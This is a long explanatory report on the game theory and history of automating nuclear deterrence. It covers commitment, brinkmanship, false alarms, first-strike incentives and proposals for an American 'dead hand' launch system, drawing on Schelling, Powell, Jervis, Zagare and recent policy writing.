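# Automated nuclear deterrence among rival states: game theory, history and experiments

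## Nuclear deterrence and what it means to automate it

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the action would benefit it. In nuclear deterrence, the threatened response is a nuclear attack. Nine states have the weapons to make such a threat: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each also needs nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. There is tension between the requirements that the weapons always be ready when ordered and that they never go off without an order.

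Software has done part of this work since the Cold War, mostly in warning and communications. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) make it possible to automate more of it, including judgements that officers and political leaders now make, and a government may fear that its rivals will do so first. Whether further automation makes nuclear war more or less likely depends on how deterrence works and which tasks machines take over.

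### Mutual assured destruction

If two states can each destroy the other's cities, whether this keeps the peace depends on which weapons would survive a surprise attack. If one state could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, it would have a reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to strike sooner. These reasons disappear if both have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which each side recognises that both have this capability. The recognition matters as much as the capability, because a state that wrongly thinks its own forces are vulnerable will act on that fear.

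States protect their second strike mainly by hiding and moving weapons. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) observed that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile ballistic missiles, missile submarines, or both, although mobile weapons are generally less accurate and carry less. But a submarine that survives an attack is of little use if the leaders are dead and the radio links are down, which is one reason governments have looked to automation.

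AI might also help an attacker. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe American worries that better sensors and autonomous systems will expose submarines, and Chinese worries about mobile launchers being tracked. Horowitz and colleagues caution that a disarming strike requires an attacker to locate its targets in real time and track them until its weapons arrive, which is much harder than spotting some of them now and then.

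### The credibility problem

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) treats much of deterrence theory as an attempt to explain why a state would carry out a threat that ensures its own destruction. If each state can inflict more harm on the other than the other could gain from war, their threats might cancel out.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. State A threatens a nuclear attack if state B seizes a disputed island. A would lose 1 unit of value if B took the island, and each side would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. Once B's troops are ashore, A must choose between losing 1 and losing 100, so it will let the island go. B can work this out in advance. The threat therefore lacks credibility, meaning that B doesn't believe A would carry it out.

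Even a slightly credible threat can deter, though. If the island is worth 1 to B, B should stay away once it thinks the chance of a nuclear response is above about 1 percent. This helps explain why nuclear weapons seem to deter large attacks on a homeland, where some retaliation is easy to imagine even though it would restore nothing the victim had lost. Scholars disagree much more about whether nuclear threats work when the stakes are smaller.

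The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state that cannot credibly threaten deliberate suicide may still credibly raise a shared risk that events will slip out of control. This is the idea behind brinkmanship. A state can also make its threat credible through commitment, which means removing or penalising its own option to back down later. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies commitment to machines, arguing that if A's computer will launch when B crosses a line, B can no longer count on A to have second thoughts.

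### Three small games

Game theory describes such situations by listing each side's choices and how each side ranks the outcomes. A payoff matrix puts this in a table, with one state's choices in the rows and the other's in the columns. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per state, in which no state can gain by changing only its own. Every state may still dislike the outcome. The matrices below are illustrations made for this report. In each cell, the row state's payoff comes first, and payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

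In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* ranks the outcomes for each driver, from best to worst, as winning, both swerving, losing, and crashing.

| Chicken | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which one side yields and the other wins. (In a third, both choose at random and sometimes crash.) Each side therefore wants to be the one that visibly cannot yield. The standard example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, though if both drivers do this, they crash. An automated nuclear threat is an attempt to make the same kind of commitment.

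The prisoner's dilemma reverses the two worst outcomes. Being the only one to hold back is now worse than mutual hostility.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arm** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. So both arm, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If they expect to keep interacting indefinitely, restraint becomes possible, because each can respond later to what the other does now.

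In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but wants to arm if it expects the other to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) uses the version known as the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

| Assurance game | Restrain | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Arm** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

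Both restraining and both arming are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the payoffs are treated as quantities and p is the probability that a state gives to its rival's restraint, restraint yields 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and arming yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If being caught unarmed is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, restraint is better only when p is above seven eighths. The threshold rises because misplaced trust does more harm, even though the gains from arming are unchanged. Jervis's central point is that much of the trouble between states comes from how much a state loses when it is exploited, and that states that can survive a mistake can wait and see.

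Automation is a prisoner's dilemma if a government would rather be the only one with automated forces than live in a world where nobody has them, and an assurance game if it prefers the reverse. Reassurance might stop a government from automating in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which outcome a government prefers, since a frightened state and a greedy one build the same things. Planners may also fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, and favoured building, without mentioning the case in which neither built.

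Unlike Rousseau's hunters, states change governments, and a leader who sincerely prefers restraint cannot bind a successor to it.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

People who call a weapon "destabilising" may mean that it weakens crisis stability or arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that no state gains by striking first, even when war looks likely, and arms-race stability means that no state gains by building up or automating its forces further. Kurita writes in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that the two, together called strategic stability, became a goal of US–Soviet arms control in the latter half of the Cold War.

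Acton argues that the two are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire its weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. States have taken steps between these extremes. On 18 October 1969, during the border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert for fear of an imminent attack. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

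The distinction is still useful because a measure can help on one timescale and hurt on the other. Adding hidden missiles makes a second strike more secure, which reduces the pressure to fire early in a crisis, but a rival may see them as preparation for attack and build more weapons in return.

Acton accepts critics' objection that wars start over politics and seldom because of force posture. He argues only that once relations have broken down, it is better if nobody feels pushed to fire by the fear that the other side is about to. Crisis stability also depends on more than weapon characteristics, including bad advice, emotion and misperception, which Cold War modellers tended to leave out because they could not quantify them.

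### Degrees of automation

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. A state can automate each function to a different extent, so its arsenal can't be classed simply as automated or not. Four degrees of automation are worth distinguishing for the decision to launch.

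| Degree | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Detects possible launches and raises an alert | Judge whether the alert is real and decide what to do |
| Decision support | Sorts information, estimates threats, recommends options | Decide on launch |
| Pre-delegated authority with a human at the end | Checks preset conditions and passes launch authority down | A duty officer makes the final decision |
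| Automated launch system | Orders or carries out the launch | Design the system, switch it on and perhaps keep an override |

Decision support is software that detects, sorts or recommends while a human still decides on launch. Warning systems are part of decision support, but they have a separate row because reporting a flash of light is a much smaller task than estimating whether a rival intends to attack.

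Horowitz and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union tried the larger task with VRYAN, a KGB computer program meant to compare American and Soviet strength and alert the leadership when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. People kept all the formal authority, but intelligence officers tended to send the program data that fitted what their leaders already feared, and its output then deepened the fear.

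The table records who has authority over a decision, but a machine can still influence that person. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, operators of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing, but they trusted a wrong signal from their automated radar. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgement, can make decision support almost equivalent to automatic action.

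Under pre-delegation, a person takes the last step in a process that a machine has started. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", describe it as pre-delegation, although popular writing tends to treat it as fully automatic. An automated launch system, once switched on, can order or carry out a nuclear launch without a further human decision. People still choose the launch conditions and whether to turn the system on, but they do so before they know what the crisis will look like.

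Promises of "human control" often don't specify how much control humans will have. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not yet defined which actions this covers. A government could keep such a promise and still use automated systems to produce everything its leader sees before deciding.

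### Fixed rules and machine learning

A system's authority is separate from how it works inside. Older automation follows if-then rules written by hand. These rules are predictable and engineers can inspect them, but they work poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples. It can detect unusual activity that no rule describes, but its outputs are hard to explain, and an adversary may cause errors with crafted inputs or by corrupting its training data.

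Either kind can be used at any of the four degrees. A doomsday machine needs only a few sensors and a rule, and a very advanced model may just summarise reports for an officer.

Both kinds of system suffer from a lack of data. No one has a record of the run-up to a real nuclear surprise attack, so the people who write rules must guess at the signs, and a learning system has no real cases to learn from. Su and colleagues suggest that this gap pushes developers toward large language models, which learn from text in general. More capable models may well reason better about a crisis, but that reasoning could be tested against a real nuclear war only if one happened.

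### Which arguments concern which degree

Disputes about nuclear automation are often confused because the two sides have different degrees of automation in mind. Horowitz and colleagues hold that good automation in early warning could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time, but that a different kind of system, the dead hand, could turn an accident into a catastrophe.

The argument that automation makes a threat more believable applies only if a state has an automated launch system, or its rival believes it has one. Survey experiments that ask people how they would respond to such a threat make the same assumption. Concerns about false alarms apply even to automated warning and decision support, and grow more serious as human checks weaken. Simulated crises in which AI models play national leaders are most relevant to decision support, because they show what advice a model might give.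 They would be relevant to launch only if a state gave a model the authority to launch.

One recurring question is how the fear of falling behind changes the equilibria of deterrence, between two states and among several. This fear arises at every degree of automation, because a government can worry about a rival's faster radar software as well as its doomsday machine. Another question is what we can learn from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. People made the decisions in that crisis, so it offers direct evidence about delegation, poor information and time pressure, but evidence about machines only by analogy.

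The last question is whether stability can survive when decisions come at machine speed. This matters most for states that might launch on warning, meaning after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Neighbouring states can have very little time to decide. Su and colleagues recount that during the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base close to nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

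## Theory: an automated threat as a commitment

Commitment and shared risk are Schelling's two answers to the credibility problem, and an automated launch system could provide either.

### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a house sale. The seller knows that the buyer values the house at $20,000, so the seller won't believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Then $16,000 really is his limit, and he only has to show the seller the contract.

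The bet works only if the seller learns of it and understands it. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The third party must also be hard for the seller to reach, because the seller could offer that person a small sum to release the buyer. An automated nuclear system has the same two weaknesses. The rival has to know about it, and whoever can switch it off can release the state from its threat, just as the third party can release the buyer from the bet.

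Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows an extreme case, a doomsday machine that a computer sets off when signaled that an enemy has attacked. Reiter (2025) recounts in the *Introduction* to a book on such commitments that Kubrick had recruited Schelling to advise on the script.

### Leaving something to chance

A state that says it *may* attack admits that it still has a choice, and its rival can guess what it will choose. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) argues that the rival can't rely on that guess when the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. Alerts, troop movements and limited fighting all raise the chance of a false alarm or a panicked decision, even if no leader would deliberately choose a suicidal war. Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where the two rivals are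 roped together and neither knows exactly where they will slip.

Schelling's ideal device for this is a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. The box runs until the rival complies, and its owner can't stop it. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the rival has less reason to test the owner's nerve and so prolong the danger. This is an early argument for automation, and it holds only if the owner cannot stop the box.

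The box is meant to make a rival do something, which is harder than deterring it. A deterrent threat requires no action unless the rival does what was forbidden, but a threat that compels usually has to start hurting both sides before the rival complies. A small risk of disaster can work for this, but certain disaster is useless. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about aggressive uses of this kind. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to guarantee retaliation, but a state could also invade a neighbour such as Estonia and threaten an automated nuclear attack on anyone who came to help. Respondents in the paper's survey found automated threats of this sort more credible.

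### How much risk is enough

Suppose state A draws a red line and connects it to a launch system. State B gains g if it crosses the line and nothing happens, loses L if it yields, and loses D in a nuclear war. Let q be the chance of a launch after a crossing, as B sees it. Crossing is then worth (1 − q)g − qD to B on average, and yielding is worth −L, so B yields if

q > (g + L)/(g + D).

With g = L = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is 2/101, or about 2 percent. The earlier island example gave 1 percent because B lost nothing by staying away. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrations made for this report. Schelling's formula for the smallest effective threat, 1/(1 + X), gives the same threshold on a scale where yielding is worth 0, crossing unpunished 1 and war −X.

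So the threat can coerce B even if B doubts that the machine would fire. If B thinks there is a one in ten chance that the machine is switched on, and a one in four chance that it would then fire, q is 2.5 percent and B should yield. This depends on the stakes being small compared with nuclear war. If g and L are both 20, the threshold rises to one third.

Beyond the threshold, extra certainty can harm A. Schelling allows for some probability P that B will cross whatever A threatens, perhaps because B has misunderstood the threat or cares more about the prize than A realised. Let P be 5 percent, and suppose that A gains 1 if B yields, gets nothing if B crosses without a launch, and loses 100 in a war. A machine that fires 2 percent of the time if B crosses is worth 0.95 − (0.05 × 0.02 × 100) = 0.85 to A. A machine that always fires if B crosses is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, which is much worse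 than making no threat. A breaks even at a launch chance of 19 percent. By this reckoning, the doomsday machine of fiction is badly designed because its launch chance is about fifty times higher than it needs to be.

The calculation assumes that P stays the same however large the threat is. If rivals vary in how much they want the prize, a bigger threat will deter more of them, so A has some reason to threaten more than the minimum.

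### A machine that fires by mistake

If the machine fires by mistake with probability a even when B yields, yielding no longer makes B safe. B then yields only if q(g + D) − a(D − L) > g + L. With the same numbers, this condition is 101q − 99a > 2.

| Chance of a launch if B complies (a) | Chance of a launch after a crossing (q) needed to make B yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.9% |
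| 10% | 11.8% |

Whether B yields depends roughly on the gap between q and a. If they are equal, B is in as much danger when it obeys as when it doesn't, so no launch risk, however high, will make it yield. Accident risk that remains when B obeys therefore weakens a threat of any given size.

If false launches come on top of the machine's response to a real crossing, they add the same risk whether B crosses or yields, and the probability of that response alone must still exceed 2 percent to deter B. But B may have choices other than crossing and yielding. When a is 5 percent, B loses almost 6 on average by yielding, instead of 1, so sabotaging the machine may look better to B than living with it.

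Accidents also harm A. Schelling compares the problem to a watchdog that bites people who weren't trespassing. If A gains 1 from B's compliance and loses 100 in a war, the threat is worth making only when the accident probability a is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. That limit applies to the total risk over the whole time the system is on, so a machine with a 0.1 percent chance of a false launch each year reaches it in ten years.

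### Contests of resolve

In the red-line example only B decides whether to run a risk. In most crises both sides do. Powell models this as a contest in which the risk of disaster rises until one state gives up or events go out of control. Each state has a level of resolve, the highest risk of nuclear disaster that it will run in order to prevail. If a state gains w by winning, loses s by submitting and loses d in a disaster, its resolve is

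R = (w + s)/(w + d).

This is the red-line threshold in other letters: B yields when the launch risk exceeds its resolve.

If both states know which of them is more resolved, even without knowing each other's exact resolve, there is no crisis. The less resolved state knows that it would eventually back down and that holding out would only expose it to danger first, so it gives way at the start. A crisis happens when each side thinks it may well be the more resolved one and expects the other to back down.

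Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which states bid in risk. The higher bidder wins, but both states run only the risk of the lower bid, because the risk stops rising when the first state quits. Since even the loser runs this risk, states are cautious. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because going further would improve its chance of winning only somewhat. The danger is greatest when it is hard to tell which state is more resolved, and falls when one side clearly looks weaker or tougher.

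Powell's model has no machines, but it suggests what effect one might have. If B can see that A cannot quit, B has no reason to start a contest. But if the two sides disagree about whether A's machine works, the machine adds to the uncertainty that causes crises. A machine that might not work coerced easily in the red-line example, but it looks worse here because A may wrongly think that B takes it seriously.

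Powell also cites Barry Nalebuff's 1986 result that if crises become dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. This holds provided that leaders know how fast the risk is rising and can still get out in time. Automation could undermine both conditions.

### How force posture sets the risk

In the 2003 model, states can only decide when to quit. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a choice about how much force to use. More force brings more military power but also more risk of escalation. The more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses. If extra power comes at a steeper price in risk, states are less likely to fight very violent wars but more likely to fight limited ones, a pattern scholars call the stability–instability paradox.

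Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, links the nuclear risk to how long a conventional war lasts. A defender chooses its forces, which give it a probability p of winning. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace, so one-sided wars end quickly and even ones drag on. Meanwhile it turns nuclear at a rate n. Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise n, along with decentralised control, larger arsenals and fighting near nuclear infrastructure. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

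n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

With α = 1 and n = 0.1, this is 2.4 percent for evenly matched sides and 0.9 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. If automation doubled n, the figures would be 4.8 and 1.8 percent.

A higher n can help or hurt the defender. If fear of a costly war restrains the challenger, more nuclear risk adds to that fear, and the defender can manage with fewer conventional forces. But if the challenger is unsure whether the defender will fight at all, more nuclear risk gives the defender another reason to stay out, so it needs stronger forces to make its resistance believable. Schram also finds that nuclear risk can push states to act harder and faster to finish early, and interprets the Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956 this way. A state facing a rival with an automated arsenal might do the same.

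Schram's results depend on the assumption that longer wars are more dangerous. Schram leaves the case in which rapid decisions raise the risk to future research, but that case may matter more for automated forces.

### When both sides commit

Schelling's 1956 essay describes an imagined negotiation by letter between two people, in which an offer binds its sender once signed. If one person signs an offer while the other's is still in the post, both are bound to incompatible positions.

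Two launch systems could do the same. Suppose A's system launches if B's troops are on the disputed island at noon, and B's system launches if they are not. Either threat might work alone. With both systems switched on, one of the conditions will be met at noon whatever anyone does. If both machines are certain to fire, the payoffs might look like this, with the row state's first:

| | Stay flexible | Switch on |
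|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Switch on** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

This is a game of chicken. If one state switches on first and the other finds out in time, the other yields and there is no war. If neither can see what the other has done, and neither has a reason to expect to be the one that yields, then in the remaining equilibrium each switches on at random with a probability of 1 percent, so both do so one time in 10,000.

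If the machines instead fire only 2 percent of the time, the threat is still just enough to make a lone rival yield. A collision now costs each side 2 on average instead of 100, so each switches its machine on half the time. Both machines are then on a quarter of the time, and the chance of war is 0.5 percent, fifty times higher than before. Real governments do not choose at random, but they do face this incentive. The smaller threat is prudent when only one state can make it, but when two can, it is more dangerous than a threat that is certain to be carried out, because both states are more willing to take the risk.

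Seeing the other side's commitment in time would solve the problem, but Schelling notes that a bargainer known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can talk them out of committing. A state might therefore want to switch on its automated threat early and stop receiving messages.

### Whether the rival will believe it

It is hard to show that a launch system works. Schelling points out that the evidence needed to prove a commitment may help the other side defeat it. A can parade a missile through its capital, but to prove that its software will launch the missile and that nobody can stop the launch, A might have to reveal code and communication links that B could attack. Even then, B could not rule out a hidden off switch.

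An override can undo the commitment. Suppose B is sure that the machine will react to a crossing, but also thinks that A's leader would cancel the launch 99 times out of 100. Then q is 1 percent, which is below the threshold, and B crosses. An override that stopped only false launches would lower a without changing q. But a leader also has a strong reason to cancel after a real crossing, since letting the launch go ahead means national suicide.

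A human leader may also be less predictable than this suggests. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), observe that unless a doomsday machine exists, someone must still choose to launch, even after an accident or a provocation. Powell had earlier objected that Schelling's threat therefore depends on somebody acting irrationally. Pauly and McDermott reply that people sometimes do, out of anger, fear or humiliation, and that rivals know this. If they are right, a state can pose a credible risk without a machine. If B already puts the chance of an angry launch above 2 percent, automation adds only its own errors to the threat.

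### Whether leaders would do it

*Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) challenges the commitment argument most directly. It argues that states do not tie their own hands in this way because they want to avoid what Reiter calls the wrong war, one they would regret having to fight. Such a war would be so harmful that they would rather accept a less credible threat and keep their freedom to decide. Reiter examines five ways in which states supposedly bind themselves: brinkmanship, alliance treaties, small "tripwire" forces abroad, leaders who are or seem mad, and automation. On automation, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025) concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war independently of human decisions, and that Perimeter is no exception.

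Reiter argues that leaders avoid automated threats partly because some of them would work and would leave no way out. Reiter allows that states may bind themselves in narrow circumstances, but only as loosely as they can. More often, they try to strengthen a threat by spending resources in advance, which leaves them free to back down later.

This fits the arithmetic above, where a guaranteed launch was worth −4.05 to the state that threatened it. The historical record is weaker evidence about the future, because it shows what leaders preferred when they usually expected to have at least a few minutes to decide. A leader who expects to have none gives up less by delegating. The argument also applies more strongly to some red lines than to others. A machine that responds to the seizure of an island could easily start a war its owner doesn't want. If the machine responds only to a massive nuclear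 attack, its owner gives up little flexibility when the attack is real, but a false alarm would start the war the owner most wanted to avoid.

### Threats that are irrational to carry out

Zagare raises a different objection, to the logic of deterrence theory itself. In the game of chicken, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. He argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that anyone who uses this game to explain the long peace of the Cold War must assume that leaders are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour developed perfect deterrence theory to avoid this contradiction. In their theory, a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be rational, and players must choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

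One of its games has three steps. A Challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, a Defender concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger either backs down or holds firm, which leads to conflict. The table shows two versions of the game. Payoffs range from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Challenger's listed first.

| Outcome | Challenger would back down | Challenger would hold firm |
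|---|---|---|
| No demand | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Defender concedes | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Defender resists, Challenger backs down | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Conflict | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

In both versions, the Defender would rather concede than fight, so its threat is not credible. Yet deterrence succeeds in the left-hand version because the Challenger would back down at the last step. The Defender can therefore safely resist, so the Challenger makes no demand. In the right-hand version, the Challenger would hold firm, so it makes a demand and the Defender concedes. Zagare concludes that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. However, deterrence always fails if the Challenger prefers conflict to the status quo.

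Zagare does not discuss automation here, but it is easy to add to the model. If the Defender in the right-hand version installs a machine that always resists, a demand leads to conflict, worth 2 to the Challenger. The Challenger therefore keeps the status quo, worth 3, and deterrence works. This does not break the rule against irrational threats, because the Defender makes its rational choice earlier, when it installs the machine, and has no choice to make after a demand. If the Defender keeps an override, it can choose again after a demand, and it will concede.

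The same device can also destroy deterrence that was working. If the machine commits the Challenger in the left-hand version to always holding firm, resistance leads to conflict, so the Defender concedes. The Challenger therefore makes its demand and gets its best outcome. Perfect deterrence theory does not rule out automated threats, but under its assumptions their effect depends on who has the machine, and it is as useful to an aggressor as to a defender.

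### The case for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the best-known proposal for such a system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They are concerned about what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and hypersonic cruise missiles might cut it to six. They fear that the president may soon have too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order, and that a rival who believes this may be tempted to strike.

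They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before responding. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seems imminent. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they face the same time pressure and become willing to negotiate. The fourth option is an AI-based command system for which the president chooses responses in advance. The system would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fits it and direct the forces.

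Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed this up as giving AI control over the launch button. That leaves out the president's part in choosing the responses, but it would still be an automated launch system because the machine would determine on its own whether an attack was under way. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI has many failures and that nuclear war, unlike the board game Go, can't be learned through repeated play. They also write that they care less about which option the country picks than about getting it to face the problem.

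Five years later they described the design in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode the system would remind the president which of these responses best fits the attack, and in automatic mode it would carry that response out. Several differently designed algorithms would interpret the sensor data, and the system would bring in a human if their readings differed. In a crisis the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary so. They argue for the system partly because a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them for it.

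O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the threat is not new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. An enemy would also feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. O'Brien doubts a computer would cope with this any better than people do. AI has improved a lot since 2019, which weakens that objection, but better reasoning cannot restore a data link the enemy has cut. O'Brien would rather give the president's aircraft the ability to refuel in flight, or send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, a sealed order telling the commander what to do if the government is gone.

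The proposal addresses a different problem from Schelling's. Few rivals would doubt that the United States would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack on its cities, but they might doubt that it still could. Submarines at sea already remove much of that doubt. The commitment is also less binding than the name "dead hand" suggests, because a president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back, and an adversary may count on that. If two rivals had such systems, each might switch to automatic in the same crisis before the other's announcement arrived, like Schelling's two bargainers with their letters in the post.

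## Theory and the warning record: speed, false alarms and striking first

Lowther and McGiffin want a machine to judge whether an attack is under way, because a president may have too little time to do it. The danger of having so little time depends on what each side would gain by firing first and how far it can trust its own alarms.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, examines whether two sides' fears of being attacked first can reinforce each other even when both calculate coolly. Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

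Suppose that a state loses F if it strikes first and S if its rival does. F is smaller than S because a first strike destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit back. Let b be the state's belief that its rival is about to attack. Waiting costs bS on average and striking costs F, so the state strikes if

b > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 80, the state waits unless it is more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. If F is 30, anything above 30 percent is enough. A state that is 40 percent sure would then start a nuclear war even though it thinks that its rival probably wasn't going to. (These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrations.)

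This simple version assumes that a first strike leaves the attacker equally badly off whether or not the rival was about to fire. Schelling's model separates the two cases. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Attacking is then the better choice when the chance that the rival will attack exceeds 1 − h. In both models, the more a first strike achieves, the less suspicion it takes to provoke one.

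Schelling found that the two sides' fears don't multiply, with each side worrying about the other's worry, if both sides calculate and both know the odds. Suppose A and B each have some chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If neither chance is high enough to make the other side strike, both can see this, and neither has anything to fear beyond those original chances. If either chance is high enough, both attack.

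For example, let A's threshold be 30 percent and B's 80 percent, and let the chance of a mistaken attack by B be 35 percent. A strikes because 35 percent exceeds its threshold. B can work this out in advance, so it is certain of an attack and strikes too, despite its high threshold. B can protect itself by making its weapons harder to destroy, which raises A's threshold. Schelling suggests that a state may even benefit from reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or from paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compares the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

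### What automation does to the threshold

Supporters and critics of automation can both use this inequality. If A's retaliation is automatic and assured, B gains little by killing A's leaders, so F rises toward S and B will rarely want to strike first. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) similarly lists more resilient second-strike forces as a possible benefit of AI. But if AI lets B find A's submarines and mobile missiles, F falls and B needs much less suspicion to strike.

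An automatic system that sometimes fires by mistake raises b as well as F. By Schelling's argument, this gives B a reason to strike only if it pushes b over the threshold; below the threshold, the danger is the mistaken launch itself.

How far F might fall depends on how many weapons an attacker would miss. Suppose A has ten submarines at sea, B has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, and these chances are independent. B then sinks all ten about 60 percent of the time. If one surviving submarine can do the full 100 of damage, F is about 40. Raising the chance per submarine to 99 percent lowers F to about 10.

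In recent work, most scholars doubt that AI will bring anyone close to such numbers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how it might happen: drones would watch mobile launchers continuously, seabed sensors would detect submarines in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and algorithms would combine the data almost in real time. He argues that it probably won't, because launchers are difficult to track until weapons arrive, and underwater drones are short of power and communicate poorly. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

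Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined submarine detection in more detail, covering technologies that included quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Among these, only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

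Others expect more from undersea sensors. Graham and Singer's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer Chinese network that runs from the seabed to space, and an article in Asia Times suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. But making it harder to cross a strait unseen is far from keeping every submarine in view at once. Sanchez's finding about existing kinds of sensor seems stronger than the forecast about coming decades, since AI may also speed up the invention of new kinds.

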